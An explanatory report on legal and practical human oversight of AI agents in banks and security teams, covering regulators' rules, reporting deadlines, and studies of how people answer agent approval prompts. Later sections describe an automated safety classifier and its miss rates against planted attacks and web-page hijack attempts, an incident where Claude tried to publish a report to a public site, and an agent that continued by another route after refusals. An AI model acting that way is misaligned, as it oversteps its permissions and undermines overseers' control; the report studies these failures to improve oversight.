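Financial regulators in the United States, the UK and Singapore have mostly addressed AI agents through guidance, which does not create a legal duty to have a person approve each action. Regulators may still criticise a firm that ignores the guidance.

No general federal law in the United States requires a person to approve an AI agent's actions. In its annual oversight report, published in December 2025, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, listed agents acting without human validation and approval as a risk and suggested that firms consider where to put a person in the loop. The report creates no new legal requirements. In 2011 guidance on model risk, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency asked banks to have informed people challenge their models, not each decision.

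California has binding rules on automated decisions, and businesses that already make such decisions must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover decisions about financial services, but the state's privacy law exempts personal data covered by the federal privacy law for financial institutions, so the rules don't apply to most of a bank's customer data.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it did not plan to write special rules for AI and would rely on its existing ones. These include the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the regime that makes named senior managers accountable for parts of the business. Both are binding, but neither requires a person to approve each action. The Prudential Regulation Authority's principles for managing model risk, in effect since May 2024, are supervisory expectations for certain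 banks.

**Singapore.** In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions, which also cover AI agents. MAS guidelines are not law, but how well a firm follows them can affect MAS's assessment of it. In January 2026, the Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for agents in every industry. It recommends human approval at important checkpoints, such as before an agent makes a payment or permanently deletes data.

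Singapore's framework is the most useful of these for writing an escalation policy because it identifies specific actions. It also accounts for whether an action is reversible, which p and the transaction's value leave out.

### What counts as meaningful intervention

Under the EU authorities' guidelines on Article 22, a decision is still solely automated if an employee routinely applies what the software recommends and has no real influence on the result. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The ICO's guidance is similar and adds that reviewers must weigh up and interpret the recommendation. California has a similar definition in binding rules, under which a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

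**Authority** means that the reviewer can reverse the agent's decision in practice. A reviewer has little authority if they can confirm a block with one click but need a manager's permission to release the payment, or if their bonus depends on agreeing with the agent.

**Competence** depends on the case. Someone who can recognise a stolen card may not know how criminals recruit people to move money through their own accounts.

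**Time** is the least precise requirement, because none of these rules sets a minimum number of minutes. The bank can still compare the time it allows with the work involved. It gives reviewers six minutes per payment, which allows 70 payments in a seven-hour day. A reviewer who decides 300 in a day has 84 seconds for each, too little time to read a payment history and phone a customer.

**Access to the evidence** includes more than p and the agent's explanation. The reviewer of the €1,800 transfer needs the payment history, the information on the receiving account and, if necessary, the customer's description of the payment.

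Uber closed several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud and maintained that employees had reviewed the cases. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic. The drivers had also had no chance to give their side before losing their accounts. A bank that closes accounts on an AI agent's recommendation faces a similar problem, so it needs records of what its reviewers did.

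Under the UK Act, a decision by the intelligence services is entirely automated only if a person had no opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. For banks and most other organisations, a decision is solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". Parliament used both tests in the same section, so an unused opportunity to intervene is unlikely to count as meaningful involvement at a bank. Firms must also consider how far profiling, the automated evaluation of a person, determined the decision. Ministers can define meaningful involvement more closely through regulations that both Houses of Parliament must approve.

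### A reviewer who approves nearly everything

A high approval rate alone does not show that a review is meaningless. If the agent is right in 98% of the cases it refers, a careful reviewer will approve about 98% of its proposals. The bank has to compare the approval rate with how often the agent is actually right.

The calibration check allows such a comparison because it found that eight of the 50 payments the agent scored at 98% were genuine. Suppose the bank sends another 50 payments like these to a reviewer before blocking them, and the reviewer approves 49 of the blocks and releases the other payment. If 16% of such payments are genuine and the reviewer recognises every one, the chance of releasing at most one is only about 0.2%. The reviewer is therefore almost certainly missing genuine payments. The reviewer may not be paying attention, or the file may lack the necessary evidence.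 Either would weaken the bank's claim that the review was meaningful.

If the agent's error rate on such payments were 2% instead of 16%, the bank should expect a reviewer to approve 49 of 50. It would still need proof that the reviewer had examined them. That proof matters more after the SCHUFA ruling, because the Court inferred heavy reliance on the score partly from how regularly a refusal followed a poor score. A court could draw the same inference from reviewers who almost always agree with an agent.

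The best defence is a record of the reviewer's own work, including which documents they opened, whether they called the customer and why they reached their conclusion. Some reversed decisions in that record help show that reviewers can overrule the agent. But a quota of reversals would be a mistake because it would push reviewers to release fraudulent transactions or reopen sound decisions to meet it.

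### Which duties remain whatever the confidence or value

The table assumes that the customer is an individual.

| Decision | Rule | What the person must do | Can confidence or value remove the duty? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse a customer's payment, EU | GDPR Article 22, if the effect is significant | Decide, or reconsider on request if the contract or consent exception applies | Confidence cannot. A low value may mean that the effect is not significant. |
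| Refuse a customer's payment, UK | UK GDPR Articles 22A to 22D, if the effect is significant | Reconsider on request, or take part beforehand if a restriction applies | Confidence cannot. A low value may mean that the effect is not significant. |
| Close an account, EU | GDPR Article 22 | Decide, unless an exception applies | No |
| Close an account, UK | UK GDPR Articles 22A to 22D | Reconsider on request, or take part beforehand if a restriction applies | No |
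| Open, refuse or close an account under money-laundering rules, EU, from 10 July 2027 | Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, Article 76(5) | Take part in the decision and ensure that it is accurate and appropriate | No |
| Increase or reduce checks on a customer, EU, from 10 July 2027 | Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, Article 76(5) | Take part in the decision and ensure that it is accurate and appropriate | No |
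| Use AI to assess creditworthiness, EU, from 2 December 2027 | AI Act Articles 14 and 26 | Supervise the system, with the power to override or stop it | No |
| Release a customer's payment | Usually none of these rules | Nothing, unless the bank's own policy requires it | There is no duty to remove, so the bank's thresholds apply. |
| Isolate a server or close a security alert | Usually none of these rules | Nothing, unless the organisation's own policy requires it | There is no duty to remove, so the organisation's thresholds apply. |

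## Reporting duties, deadlines and payment holds

An AI agent's findings can create legal duties even when no rule requires a person to approve its actions. A bank may have to report a suspected crime, notify a regulator of an attack, or decide by a certain day what to do with a payment it has held. The deadlines for these duties limit how long an escalated case can wait for a reviewer.

### Suspicious activity reports in the United States

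Banks report suspected money laundering and other crimes to the authorities in suspicious activity reports (SARs). A US bank must file one for transactions totalling $5,000 or more if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that they may involve illegal activity, are designed to evade reporting rules or have no apparent lawful purpose. It must report suspected crimes by its own insiders whatever the amount, according to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that US bank examiners use.

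The bank as a whole has the duty to report. The manual describes the final decision maker as an individual or a committee, so a person should decide whether to file the report, though an agent can collect the transactions and draft it.

A bank must file a suspicious activity report within 30 calendar days of the "initial detection" of facts that may justify one, or within 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. The period begins once the bank has reviewed the activity and determined that it is suspicious. A flag from monitoring software does not start the period, because an inheritance or a house sale can also look unusual. In an example from BankersOnline's *Date of "Initial Detection" and the 30-Day SAR Clock*, the 30 days start when an analyst concludes that a customer split cash into two deposits of $9,900 to avoid the $10,000 reporting limit.

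Examiners expect a bank to finish reviewing alerts within a reasonable period, so leaving them unread does not give it more time. If a crime needs immediate attention, such as an ongoing laundering scheme, the bank must also telephone law enforcement at once.

The manual's distinction between software that flags activity and a bank that reviews it is less clear when an agent does both. An agent that has read the account history and ruled out innocent explanations has done much of the review. A cautious bank would count the 30 days from the agent's conclusion, and it loses little time by doing so if an analyst reads the case within a day or two.

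*Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), issued by the US Treasury's financial crime unit (FinCEN) and the bank regulators, states that a bank need not report transactions near the $10,000 limit unless it has reason to suspect evasion. The bank also need not document a decision not to file. It should still keep a short record when an agent proposed that decision, because it needs known outcomes to check the agent's calibration.

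### Suspicion under British law

In the UK, the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 places the duty on individuals. A bank employee who knows or suspects that someone is laundering money, or has reasonable grounds to, must tell the bank's nominated officer as soon as practicable. That officer decides whether to report to the National Crime Agency (NCA), also as soon as practicable. The Act has no 30-day allowance and no general minimum amount for reporting.

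The standard for suspicion is low. In *R v Da Silva* (2006), the Court of Appeal said that a person suspects something if they think there is a possibility, "more than fanciful", that the relevant facts exist. Although an agent's score is not itself a person's suspicion, an employee who reads the score and the evidence behind it may have reasonable grounds for suspicion, whether or not they suspect anything.

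The agent therefore cannot use the cost-based thresholds to decide which cases to report. If a review costs £5, the agent would release a £50 payment with a 6% probability of fraud, because the expected loss is £3. But the same evidence might still give grounds to suspect money laundering. The agent needs a separate way to refer such cases to the nominated officer, whatever the amount.

### What the customer may not learn

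A US bank that reports a transaction must not tell anyone involved that it has done so. Even the fact that no report exists is confidential, according to the FFIEC. In the UK, a bank employee who reveals a report commits the crime of tipping off if the disclosure is likely to prejudice an investigation.

An agent that writes to customers can break these rules in one careless sentence. The safest design keeps reports, and any field that shows whether one exists, out of the data this agent can read. Customers can also infer a report if the bank explains every account closure except those of accounts it has reported.

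### Deadlines for security incidents

An attack on a company's systems can trigger several reporting rules at once. NIS2, an EU directive, covers sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers EU financial firms, which report under it instead of NIS2. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its disclosure rule for listed companies in 2023.

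| Rule | Trigger | What starts the clock | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 33 | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Awareness of the breach | 72 hours where feasible, with reasons for any delay |
| NIS2 | A significant incident | Awareness of the incident | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report a month after that notice |
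| DORA | A major incident | Classification as major, and awareness | First notice within four hours of classification and 24 hours of awareness, a second report 72 hours after the first notice, final report a month after the second |
| SEC rule | A material incident, meaning one that matters to investors | The company's decision that it is material | Four business days |

The United States also plans a reporting rule for critical infrastructure under a law called CIRCIA. Organisations would have 72 hours to report an incident after reasonably believing it had occurred, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule had been at the White House for review since 1 October 2026 and was still pending on 10 November. For now, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA, the US cybersecurity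 agency.

The GDPR deadline for reporting breaches is currently 72 hours but may become longer. The Commission has proposed extending it to 96 hours and requiring notice only of higher-risk breaches, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. In their negotiating position, member states would replace the proposed single EU entry point for reports with one in each country, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

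### When an organisation becomes "aware"

Under the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023), an organisation is aware of a breach once it has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. It may first investigate for a short time and does not count as aware while it does so. For example, an organisation that detects a possible intrusion becomes aware when it checks its systems and confirms that the intruder reached personal data. The Commission's 2024 implementing regulation for cloud providers and similar firms uses the same test of reasonable certainty for NIS2.

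An agent's first alert therefore starts a duty to investigate, but does not normally start the 72-hour notification period. Under the EDPB guidelines, an organisation that responds too slowly to an alert about a real breach may be treated as having failed to notify. The maximum fine for that failure is €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

It is harder to say whether an organisation is aware of a breach when the agent has finished its investigation but nobody has read the result. The guidelines partly support waiting for a person, because they direct security information to a "responsible person or persons" who establish whether a breach has occurred. But the awareness that matters is the organisation's, and it must have technical measures in place to establish a breach immediately. A bank that lets its agent close alerts without review would also find it hard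 to argue that the agent's finding of a breach does not count until a person reads it.

Whether the 72 hours start when the agent makes its finding probably depends more on the agent's evidence than on its confidence. If the logs show a customer file arriving on an outside server, the bank had clear evidence of a breach from the moment the agent found them. If the agent reported a probability of 0.97 because of an odd login, the bank had a strong reason to investigate but not yet reasonable certainty that anyone had taken personal data. Since the point is unsettled, the bank should plan its deadlines from the agent's finding, which usually leaves it a few hours less than the full 72.

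Wrongly closed alerts, which were common in the ALERT-BENCH test, carry a greater risk. If a breach comes to light weeks later, the bank's records may show that its agent had the evidence and dismissed it. This is a reason to make alerts involving personal data harder to close than others.

If a bank buys its monitoring from a vendor that processes personal data for it, the EDPB considers the bank aware of a breach, in principle, once the vendor reports it to the bank. The vendor must do so without undue delay and should not wait to assess the risk to customers, which is the bank's job. The contract should therefore set a time limit for reporting that starts when the vendor's agent detects the breach.

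DORA's four-hour deadline starts when a bank classifies an incident as major, and the SEC's four-business-day deadline starts when a company decides an incident is material. If an agent could classify an incident as major alone at 02:10, the bank's first notice would be due at 06:10, perhaps before anyone had read the file. It is better for the agent to propose a classification and wake a person to confirm it. Postponing the decision gains little, because DORA also requires the first notice within 24 hours of the bank becoming aware of the incident. The SEC requires companies to decide on materiality without unreasonable delay, and gives deliberately postponing a board committee's meeting as an example of such delay.

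### How long a payment may wait

A British bank must usually get the money to the payee's account by the end of the business day after it receives the order, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *RPC opinion*. Since 30 October 2024, it has been able to hold a payment longer if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. It must establish those grounds by the end of the next business day, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024). It may then hold the payment until the end of the fourth business day after receiving the order.

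Suppose a customer orders a payment on a Thursday, and the bank's business days are Monday to Friday. The bank must have its grounds for holding the payment by the end of Friday, and must release or refuse it by the end of the following Wednesday.

The FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) requires an objective factual foundation for the longer hold and treats an unusual transaction only as a reason to start asking questions. A British bank could not use the longer hold on a payment like the €1,800 transfer just because its rules had flagged it as unusual for the customer. The bank would need further evidence, such as another customer's report that the receiving account belongs to a fraudster.

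The extra days are meant to give the bank time to contact the payer or others, such as the police, and the hold may last no longer than that takes. Cases should not spend those days waiting in a queue, so the first review should happen by the end of the next business day, unless the agent has already established the grounds and begun those enquiries.

A modest backlog can push cases past this limit. If the agent sends 800 cases each business day to reviewers who can decide 700, the queue grows by 100 a day. After eight business days, 800 cases are waiting, and reviewers will not reach 100 of them by the end of the next business day.

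The bank must tell the payer about the delay, the reasons for it and anything she needs to do, according to EMM Legal's *The new Payment Services Amendment Regulations 2024 gives banks more time*. It also owes her any interest and charges that the delay directly causes, such as a late fee on her credit card. The FCA guidance excludes wider losses, such as a missed investment.

A bank's duty to tell a customer why it has delayed a payment can conflict with the ban on tipping off. The FCA treats the test for delaying a payment as separate from the test for reporting suspected crime, so a bank may have to do one and not the other. If its enquiries lead it to suspect the customer, it no longer has to tell her its concerns. An agent that drafts the notice explaining the delay should check with a person whenever suspicion shifts to the customer.

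A bank may have to hold a payment for much longer if it suspects that the money already comes from crime, for example because a fraudster is moving it on. Sending the money could then be a money-laundering offence unless the NCA consents. The NCA has seven working days to respond, and if it refuses, the bank must wait another 31 days, which a court can extend.

EU law gives reviewers less time than UK law. Under the current Payment Services Directive, an ordinary electronic euro transfer must arrive by the end of the next business day, and the directive has no equivalent of the UK's four-day hold. An instant euro transfer must arrive within ten seconds at any hour. Since 9 October 2025, euro-area banks that offer ordinary transfers have also had to let customers send instant ones.

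| Payment | Latest time to release or refuse it |
| --- | --- |
| Instant euro transfer, EU | Within ten seconds |
| Ordinary euro transfer, EU | In time to arrive by the end of the next business day |
| UK transfer without reasonable grounds for suspicion | In time to arrive by the end of the next business day |
| UK transfer with reasonable grounds for suspicion | End of the fourth business day |

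Instant payments must go through within ten seconds, which is too short for a person to review the file, so the agent can only release or refuse them. Refusing then becomes the cheapest decision on the €1,800 transfer. It costs €18.80 on average, compared with €108 for releasing, so the agent should refuse even though 94 of every 100 such payments are genuine. Refusing is cheaper than releasing whenever p, the probability of fraud, is above about 1.1%.

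The bank can reduce the harm by inviting the customer to send the money as an ordinary transfer, which gives a reviewer time to phone her. The bank needs a contract term that covers suspected fraud, because the directive otherwise restricts its right to refuse an order. It may also have to provide human intervention if the refusal affects the customer significantly.

### An attack at 02:00 on a Saturday

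Suppose an agent at a euro-area bank finds at 02:00 on a Saturday that someone has used an unknown device to log in as a customer-service employee. The intruder has reset 40 customers' passwords, ordered transfers from their accounts and apparently copied a file on 12,000 customers to an outside server. The agent gives the case a p of 0.97.

The agent immediately suspends the employee's login and refuses the instant transfers. It then wakes the duty incident manager, who must decide whether to take the whole customer-service system offline. Taking it offline would stop the intruder from using other stolen logins but prevent customers from reporting lost cards.

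At 02:45, the manager reads the logs and confirms that the file left the bank. At 03:30, the manager classifies the incident as major because the intruder got into a critical system and took data. DORA's first notice is now due by 07:30. When a deadline falls on a weekend, some smaller financial firms may wait until noon on the next working day, but banks may not delay their first two reports this way.

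| Task | Who does it | Latest time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suspend the login and refuse instant transfers | Agent | Within seconds |
| Decide whether to take the system offline | Duty manager, woken at 02:00 | At once |
| Confirm the data leak and classify the incident | Duty manager, using the agent's evidence | Early enough to send the first notice within 24 hours of awareness |
| Send the first DORA notice | Duty manager, from the agent's draft | Saturday 07:30 |
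| Warn the affected customers, if the risk to them is high | Privacy and customer staff | As soon as reasonably feasible, here Saturday morning |
| Decide on doubtful ordinary transfers | Fraud reviewers | In time to arrive by the end of Tuesday |
| Notify the data protection authority | Data protection officer, from the agent's draft | Tuesday 02:00, counting from the agent's finding |
| Report suspected money laundering | Money-laundering officer | Promptly, with the suspected payments stopped meanwhile |

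The Tuesday deadline for ordinary transfers assumes that the bank's business days are Monday to Friday, so a Saturday order counts as received on Monday. The customers whose passwords the intruder reset should hear from the bank much sooner.

The agent can prepare most of the paperwork. A GDPR notice must describe the breach, its likely consequences and the bank's response, and name a contact. The EDPB guidelines allow approximate numbers and notices sent in stages, so the agent can draft a first version with an estimate such as "about 12,000 customers" while the investigation continues. A person should check the draft, because the agent may have mistaken an attempted download for a completed one.

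If nobody looked at the case until 09:00 on Monday, the bank would still have 17 hours to send the GDPR notice, but DORA's 24-hour limit, counted from the agent's finding, would have passed 31 hours earlier. DORA allows a later first notice if a firm recognises an incident as major only after the first day, but a bank that had left the alert unread for 55 hours could hardly rely on that. The intruder might also have spent the weekend using another stolen login.

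If the same attack hit a listed American bank, the bank would still have to wake someone on Saturday to stop it, but more of the reporting could wait until Monday. If an analyst determined that day that the transfers were suspicious, the bank would have 30 days to file a SAR. If its managers also judged the incident material on Monday, the SEC filing would be due on Friday.

The agent can also use the cost-based threshold to decide when to wake someone. If a night call costs €300 and leaving a real attack until morning costs an extra €30,000, the agent should call the manager once p, the probability of a real attack, exceeds 1%. The policy must state what the agent does if the manager does not answer.

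## How people respond when an agent asks them to decide

The bank's review range assumes that reviewers always decide correctly. If they approve whatever the agent submits, a €5 review of a €100 payment has no benefit. Researchers have begun to measure how people decide, mostly by studying users of coding agents and personal assistants. Few published experiments have tested security staff.

### Approval rates in ordinary use

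Claude Code users approve 97% of its approval prompts, according to Anthropic. As with the bank's reviewers, a high approval rate alone does not prove carelessness, because most of the commands are routine. But users reject 39% of its plans. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that people examine plans more closely than single commands. Developers may also reject plans because they prefer a different design, so the 39% doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step.

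Users also arrange to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without asking. Many of these rules allow any Python script, which in practice allows almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions start with all prompts switched off. An approval rate counts only the prompts people still see, so it leaves out all these decisions. A bank could have the same problem if its reviewers can add payees to an approved list to shorten their queue.

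### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous request during a coding study. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with those of Claude Code's automated check on the same commands.

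The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The check stopped 937, or 89%. The published figures also show how far the two overlapped:

| | Tester approved | Tester refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Check blocked | 800 | 137 |
| Check allowed | 110 | 6 |

Requiring both the check and the tester to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. Of the 116 dangerous commands that the check allowed, testers refused about 5%. A person who reviewed only the commands that had passed the check might do better because they would have fewer to read, but the experiment provides no evidence of this.

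The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the share stopped by the check stayed level. Declining attention is the obvious explanation, but Anthropic's article does not explain how the vendor chose when to show the command. If the timing was not random, testers who clicked through prompts quickly may have been more likely to see the command late. Declining attention also cannot explain most of the failures, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

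The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual, but people who know they are being evaluated are often more careful. Some testers may have read the command and failed to see the danger, which would call for a different remedy from inattention. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the result supports its decision to make the check the default. The article gives no figures for how many harmless commands testers refused, or how many the check would have blocked, in the same sessions. In Anthropic's earlier measurement on its own traffic, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions.

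Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems flagged between May and June 2026. A model graded the harm in each and how explicitly the user asked for it. Serious harm that the user did not explicitly request, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing different work.

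### How the automated check works

The check, called auto mode, applies the user's own rules before the classifier, except rules so broad that they would let almost every command skip the classifier. The classifier then looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.

For some commands, the classifier receives extra facts. Before the agent publishes code, for example, the system checks whether the destination is public or private, because a command that is routine for a private destination can leak code if the destination is public. The classifier is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside server. A user who wants one of these has to run the command herself or leave auto mode.

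In one incident at Anthropic, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. A check blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do next.

Claude Code switches to approval prompts after the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. People therefore take over when the agent has repeatedly tried actions that the check flagged as dangerous, and they decide through the same kind of prompt that the testers mostly approved. The switch may lead them to read more carefully, but Anthropic reports no measurement of how well users decide after it.

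Besides the 11% of commands it missed in the experiment, the check missed 17% of the 52 real dangerous actions in the earlier test. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had never seen some of the attacks in the final test, so memorising examples cannot explain all of the improvement. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate for ordinary use, since the attacks were designed to find the classifier's weaknesses.

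In another commissioned test, three Claude models with auto mode on each faced 720 attempts to hijack them through malicious web pages and files, and none succeeded. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the latest models without such safeguards, so the test is better evidence of the models' own resistance than of the check's effect.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice can be consistent with the experiment, because examining one important change is a different task from answering the sixtieth prompt of the afternoon.

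### Security analysts and an agent's mistakes

Microsoft tested how professional security analysts respond to its phishing triage agent. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, randomly divided 167 analysts into three groups, and each analyst sorted 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group worked without the agent. Another saw the agent's verdict on each email and could read a short explanation. The third saw no verdicts but received the emails in the agent's order, with suspected attacks first.

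The agent had judged all 93 emails in the original pool correctly, so Bono created artificial mistakes. Each analyst's queue included a malicious email that the agent appeared to call harmless and a harmless one that it appeared to call malicious. For each false verdict, Bono borrowed an explanation that seemed to fit the email. The analysts who saw the verdicts learned that about 95% of the agent's "harmless" verdicts and 80% of its "malicious" ones were correct.

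| Agent's verdict | Analyst's answer | With verdicts shown | Without the agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious, correct | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, correct | Harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Malicious, wrong | Malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, wrong | Harmless | 46% | 17% |

Analysts without the agent missed 17% of the planted threats, about the same as for other malicious emails. Those who saw the agent call the email harmless missed 46%. This gap of 29 percentage points is unlikely to be chance, but it could plausibly be from 12 to 46 points because each analyst judged only one such email.

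When the agent wrongly called an email malicious, the difference between the groups was small and not statistically significant. Bono concludes that analysts do not accept the agent's verdict that an email is malicious without checking it. The trial was too small to settle that, since an effect of up to about 25 points would also fit the data.

The agent's correct verdicts helped analysts, especially by reducing false alarms on harmless emails such as newsletters. But when the agent wrongly judged an attack harmless, its reassurance led analysts to let the attack through.

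Bono recommends letting the agent close the emails it calls harmless, as Microsoft's product already does, because analysts would mostly agree with it anyway. But the analysts who saw the false reassurance still caught 54% of the planted threats, and automatic closure would have caught none. Whether it is worth having people read these emails depends on how often the agent is wrong:

| Share of "harmless" verdicts that are wrong | Threats caught per 1,000 emails read | False alarms for each threat caught |
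| --- | --- | --- |
| One in 20, as in the trial | 27 | About 5 |
| One in 1,000 | About 0.5 | About 260 |

If a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the analysts' reading can save more than it costs in the first case if their time is cheap enough, but it cannot in the second.

The finding matters for the bank because most of the payments it sends to reviewers are probably genuine. In the calibration check, the agent gave 350 of the 450 payments in the review range a probability of fraud below 50%. If the files for those payments opened with the verdict "probably genuine", reviewers would be more likely to release them, and releasing a fraudulent payment costs more than holding a genuine one.

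Bono's analysts did much better than Anthropic's testers, even when shown a false verdict. The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the reason, but some of the differences may help explain it. The analysts' whole task was to find threats, and correctly identifying a malicious email earned them four times as many points towards their pay as identifying a harmless one. A fifth of their emails were malicious. The testers were trying to write code, and each met a single dangerous command among routine ones.

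A payment reviewer's work looks more like the analysts'. In the calibration check, 128 of the 450 payments in the review range (28%) were frauds. The resemblance is weaker for payments reviewed only because they exceed a value limit, since far fewer of those are likely to be fraudulent. Payment reviewers can also phone the customer, and they work through queues for months, while the trial covered a single queue of 25 emails. Bono's percentages are therefore a poor substitute for a bank's own measurements.

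### Rules that people write in advance

If people answer individual prompts badly, they might do better by setting rules beforehand. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this in a preregistered study, with outcomes and analysis fixed before the data came in. In August 2026, 113 people without a professional software background supervised a simulated assistant through one day of emails and travel. The assistant proposed 11 actions that were necessary for its tasks and seven that went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

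One group approved or refused each action. In the second, a model had already allowed eight actions and sent the other ten to the person, including all seven that overreached. The third group wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

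| | Every action | Model's selection | Own rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent deciding, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Approved, of the overreaching actions shown | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Carried out, of all overreaching actions | 40.3% | 46.1% | 60.4% |

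People in the first two groups saw all seven overreaching actions, while those in the third saw an action only if they had chosen "ask" for its category. Anyone who had chosen "never" had already refused, and that refusal does not count towards the third group's 66.8%. So although 66.8% is much higher than the other rates, it does not show that writing rules made people more willing to approve.

Of the 35 people who wrote rules, 23 chose "ask" for private data, ten chose "never" and two chose "allow". When asked, 17 of the 23 (74%) approved the request. So the assistant read the private messages of 19 of the 35 people (54%), compared with 35% of those who decided on every action.

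The last row of the table avoids this problem because it covers all seven actions for everyone. After adjustment, the share of overreaching actions stopped was 20 percentage points lower in the group with its own rules than in the group that decided on everything, with a plausible range of 8 to 32. The 14-point gap between the group with its own rules and the group that used the model's selection was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Nineteen of the 35 people in the group with its own rules came from a later round of recruitment in which everyone was assigned to that group, which weakens the randomisation. But among the 94 people from the initial round, the gap with the group that decided on everything was 25 points, so the later recruits did not create it.

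The rules mostly failed because people set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which only postponed the decision. Every private-data action in the study was an overreach, so "never" would have stopped them all without blocking anything useful, but only ten people chose it. Before the simulated day began, participants had also said how the assistant should handle similar actions. Under their rules, the assistant later asked them about 56 actions of the kind they had said it should never take, and they approved 24.

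An action can overreach without being harmful. Nearly all participants approved a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight, and many would have welcomed it. No one's real money or messages were at stake. Still, participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so that feeling is a poor indicator of how much they stopped.

The group whose prompts the model selected is the closest to an escalation policy. The model sent every overreaching action to a person, and people approved nearly half of them. Cutting the prompts from 18 to ten did not produce more refusals. Blocking an action is safer than escalating it when there is no good reason for the action. For example, if a payment-screening agent asks to raise its own value limit, the system should refuse the request without sending it to a reviewer.

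### What developers say about their own decisions

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% that they skim them and 21% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The researchers consider this an underestimate because people were judging themselves. The respondents were volunteers, many recruited through professional contacts and online forums.

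Most respondents said they check requests more carefully when they look risky. About 77% do so when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% when a request is unexpected. This is a sensible way to use limited time, but it gives the least protection against harmful requests that look routine. A payment reviewer who works this way would examine a large transfer abroad but approve, with little checking, a fraudulent payment that resembles the customer's monthly rent.

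About 62% also said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% said they would never give it full administrative control of a computer. Yan's participants, a different group, approved things they had earlier ruled out, which is a reason to enforce such limits in code.

Several interviewees blamed deadlines for approving requests without reading them. One described having three hours to deliver work and reading nothing the agent produced. Others said there were too many requests to read or that the requests had become familiar. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn developers of permission systems not to treat repeated approvals as a preference. The warning also applies to organisations that train a security agent on reviewers' past decisions. If reviewers approved 300 payments without reading them, the agent would learn from those approvals as if someone had examined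 each one. The organisation should train and calibrate the agent on which payments later proved fraudulent.

A refusal can be ambiguous too. One interviewee refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and carried on by another route. The interviewee could not tell whether the new route respected the refusals. Suppose an analyst refuses to let a security agent read an employee's mailbox, and the agent reads the same messages in a backup. Whether the agent obeyed depends on whether the refusal covered the messages or only the mailbox. The form the analyst uses to decide should make clear what a refusal covers.

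### When there is no right answer

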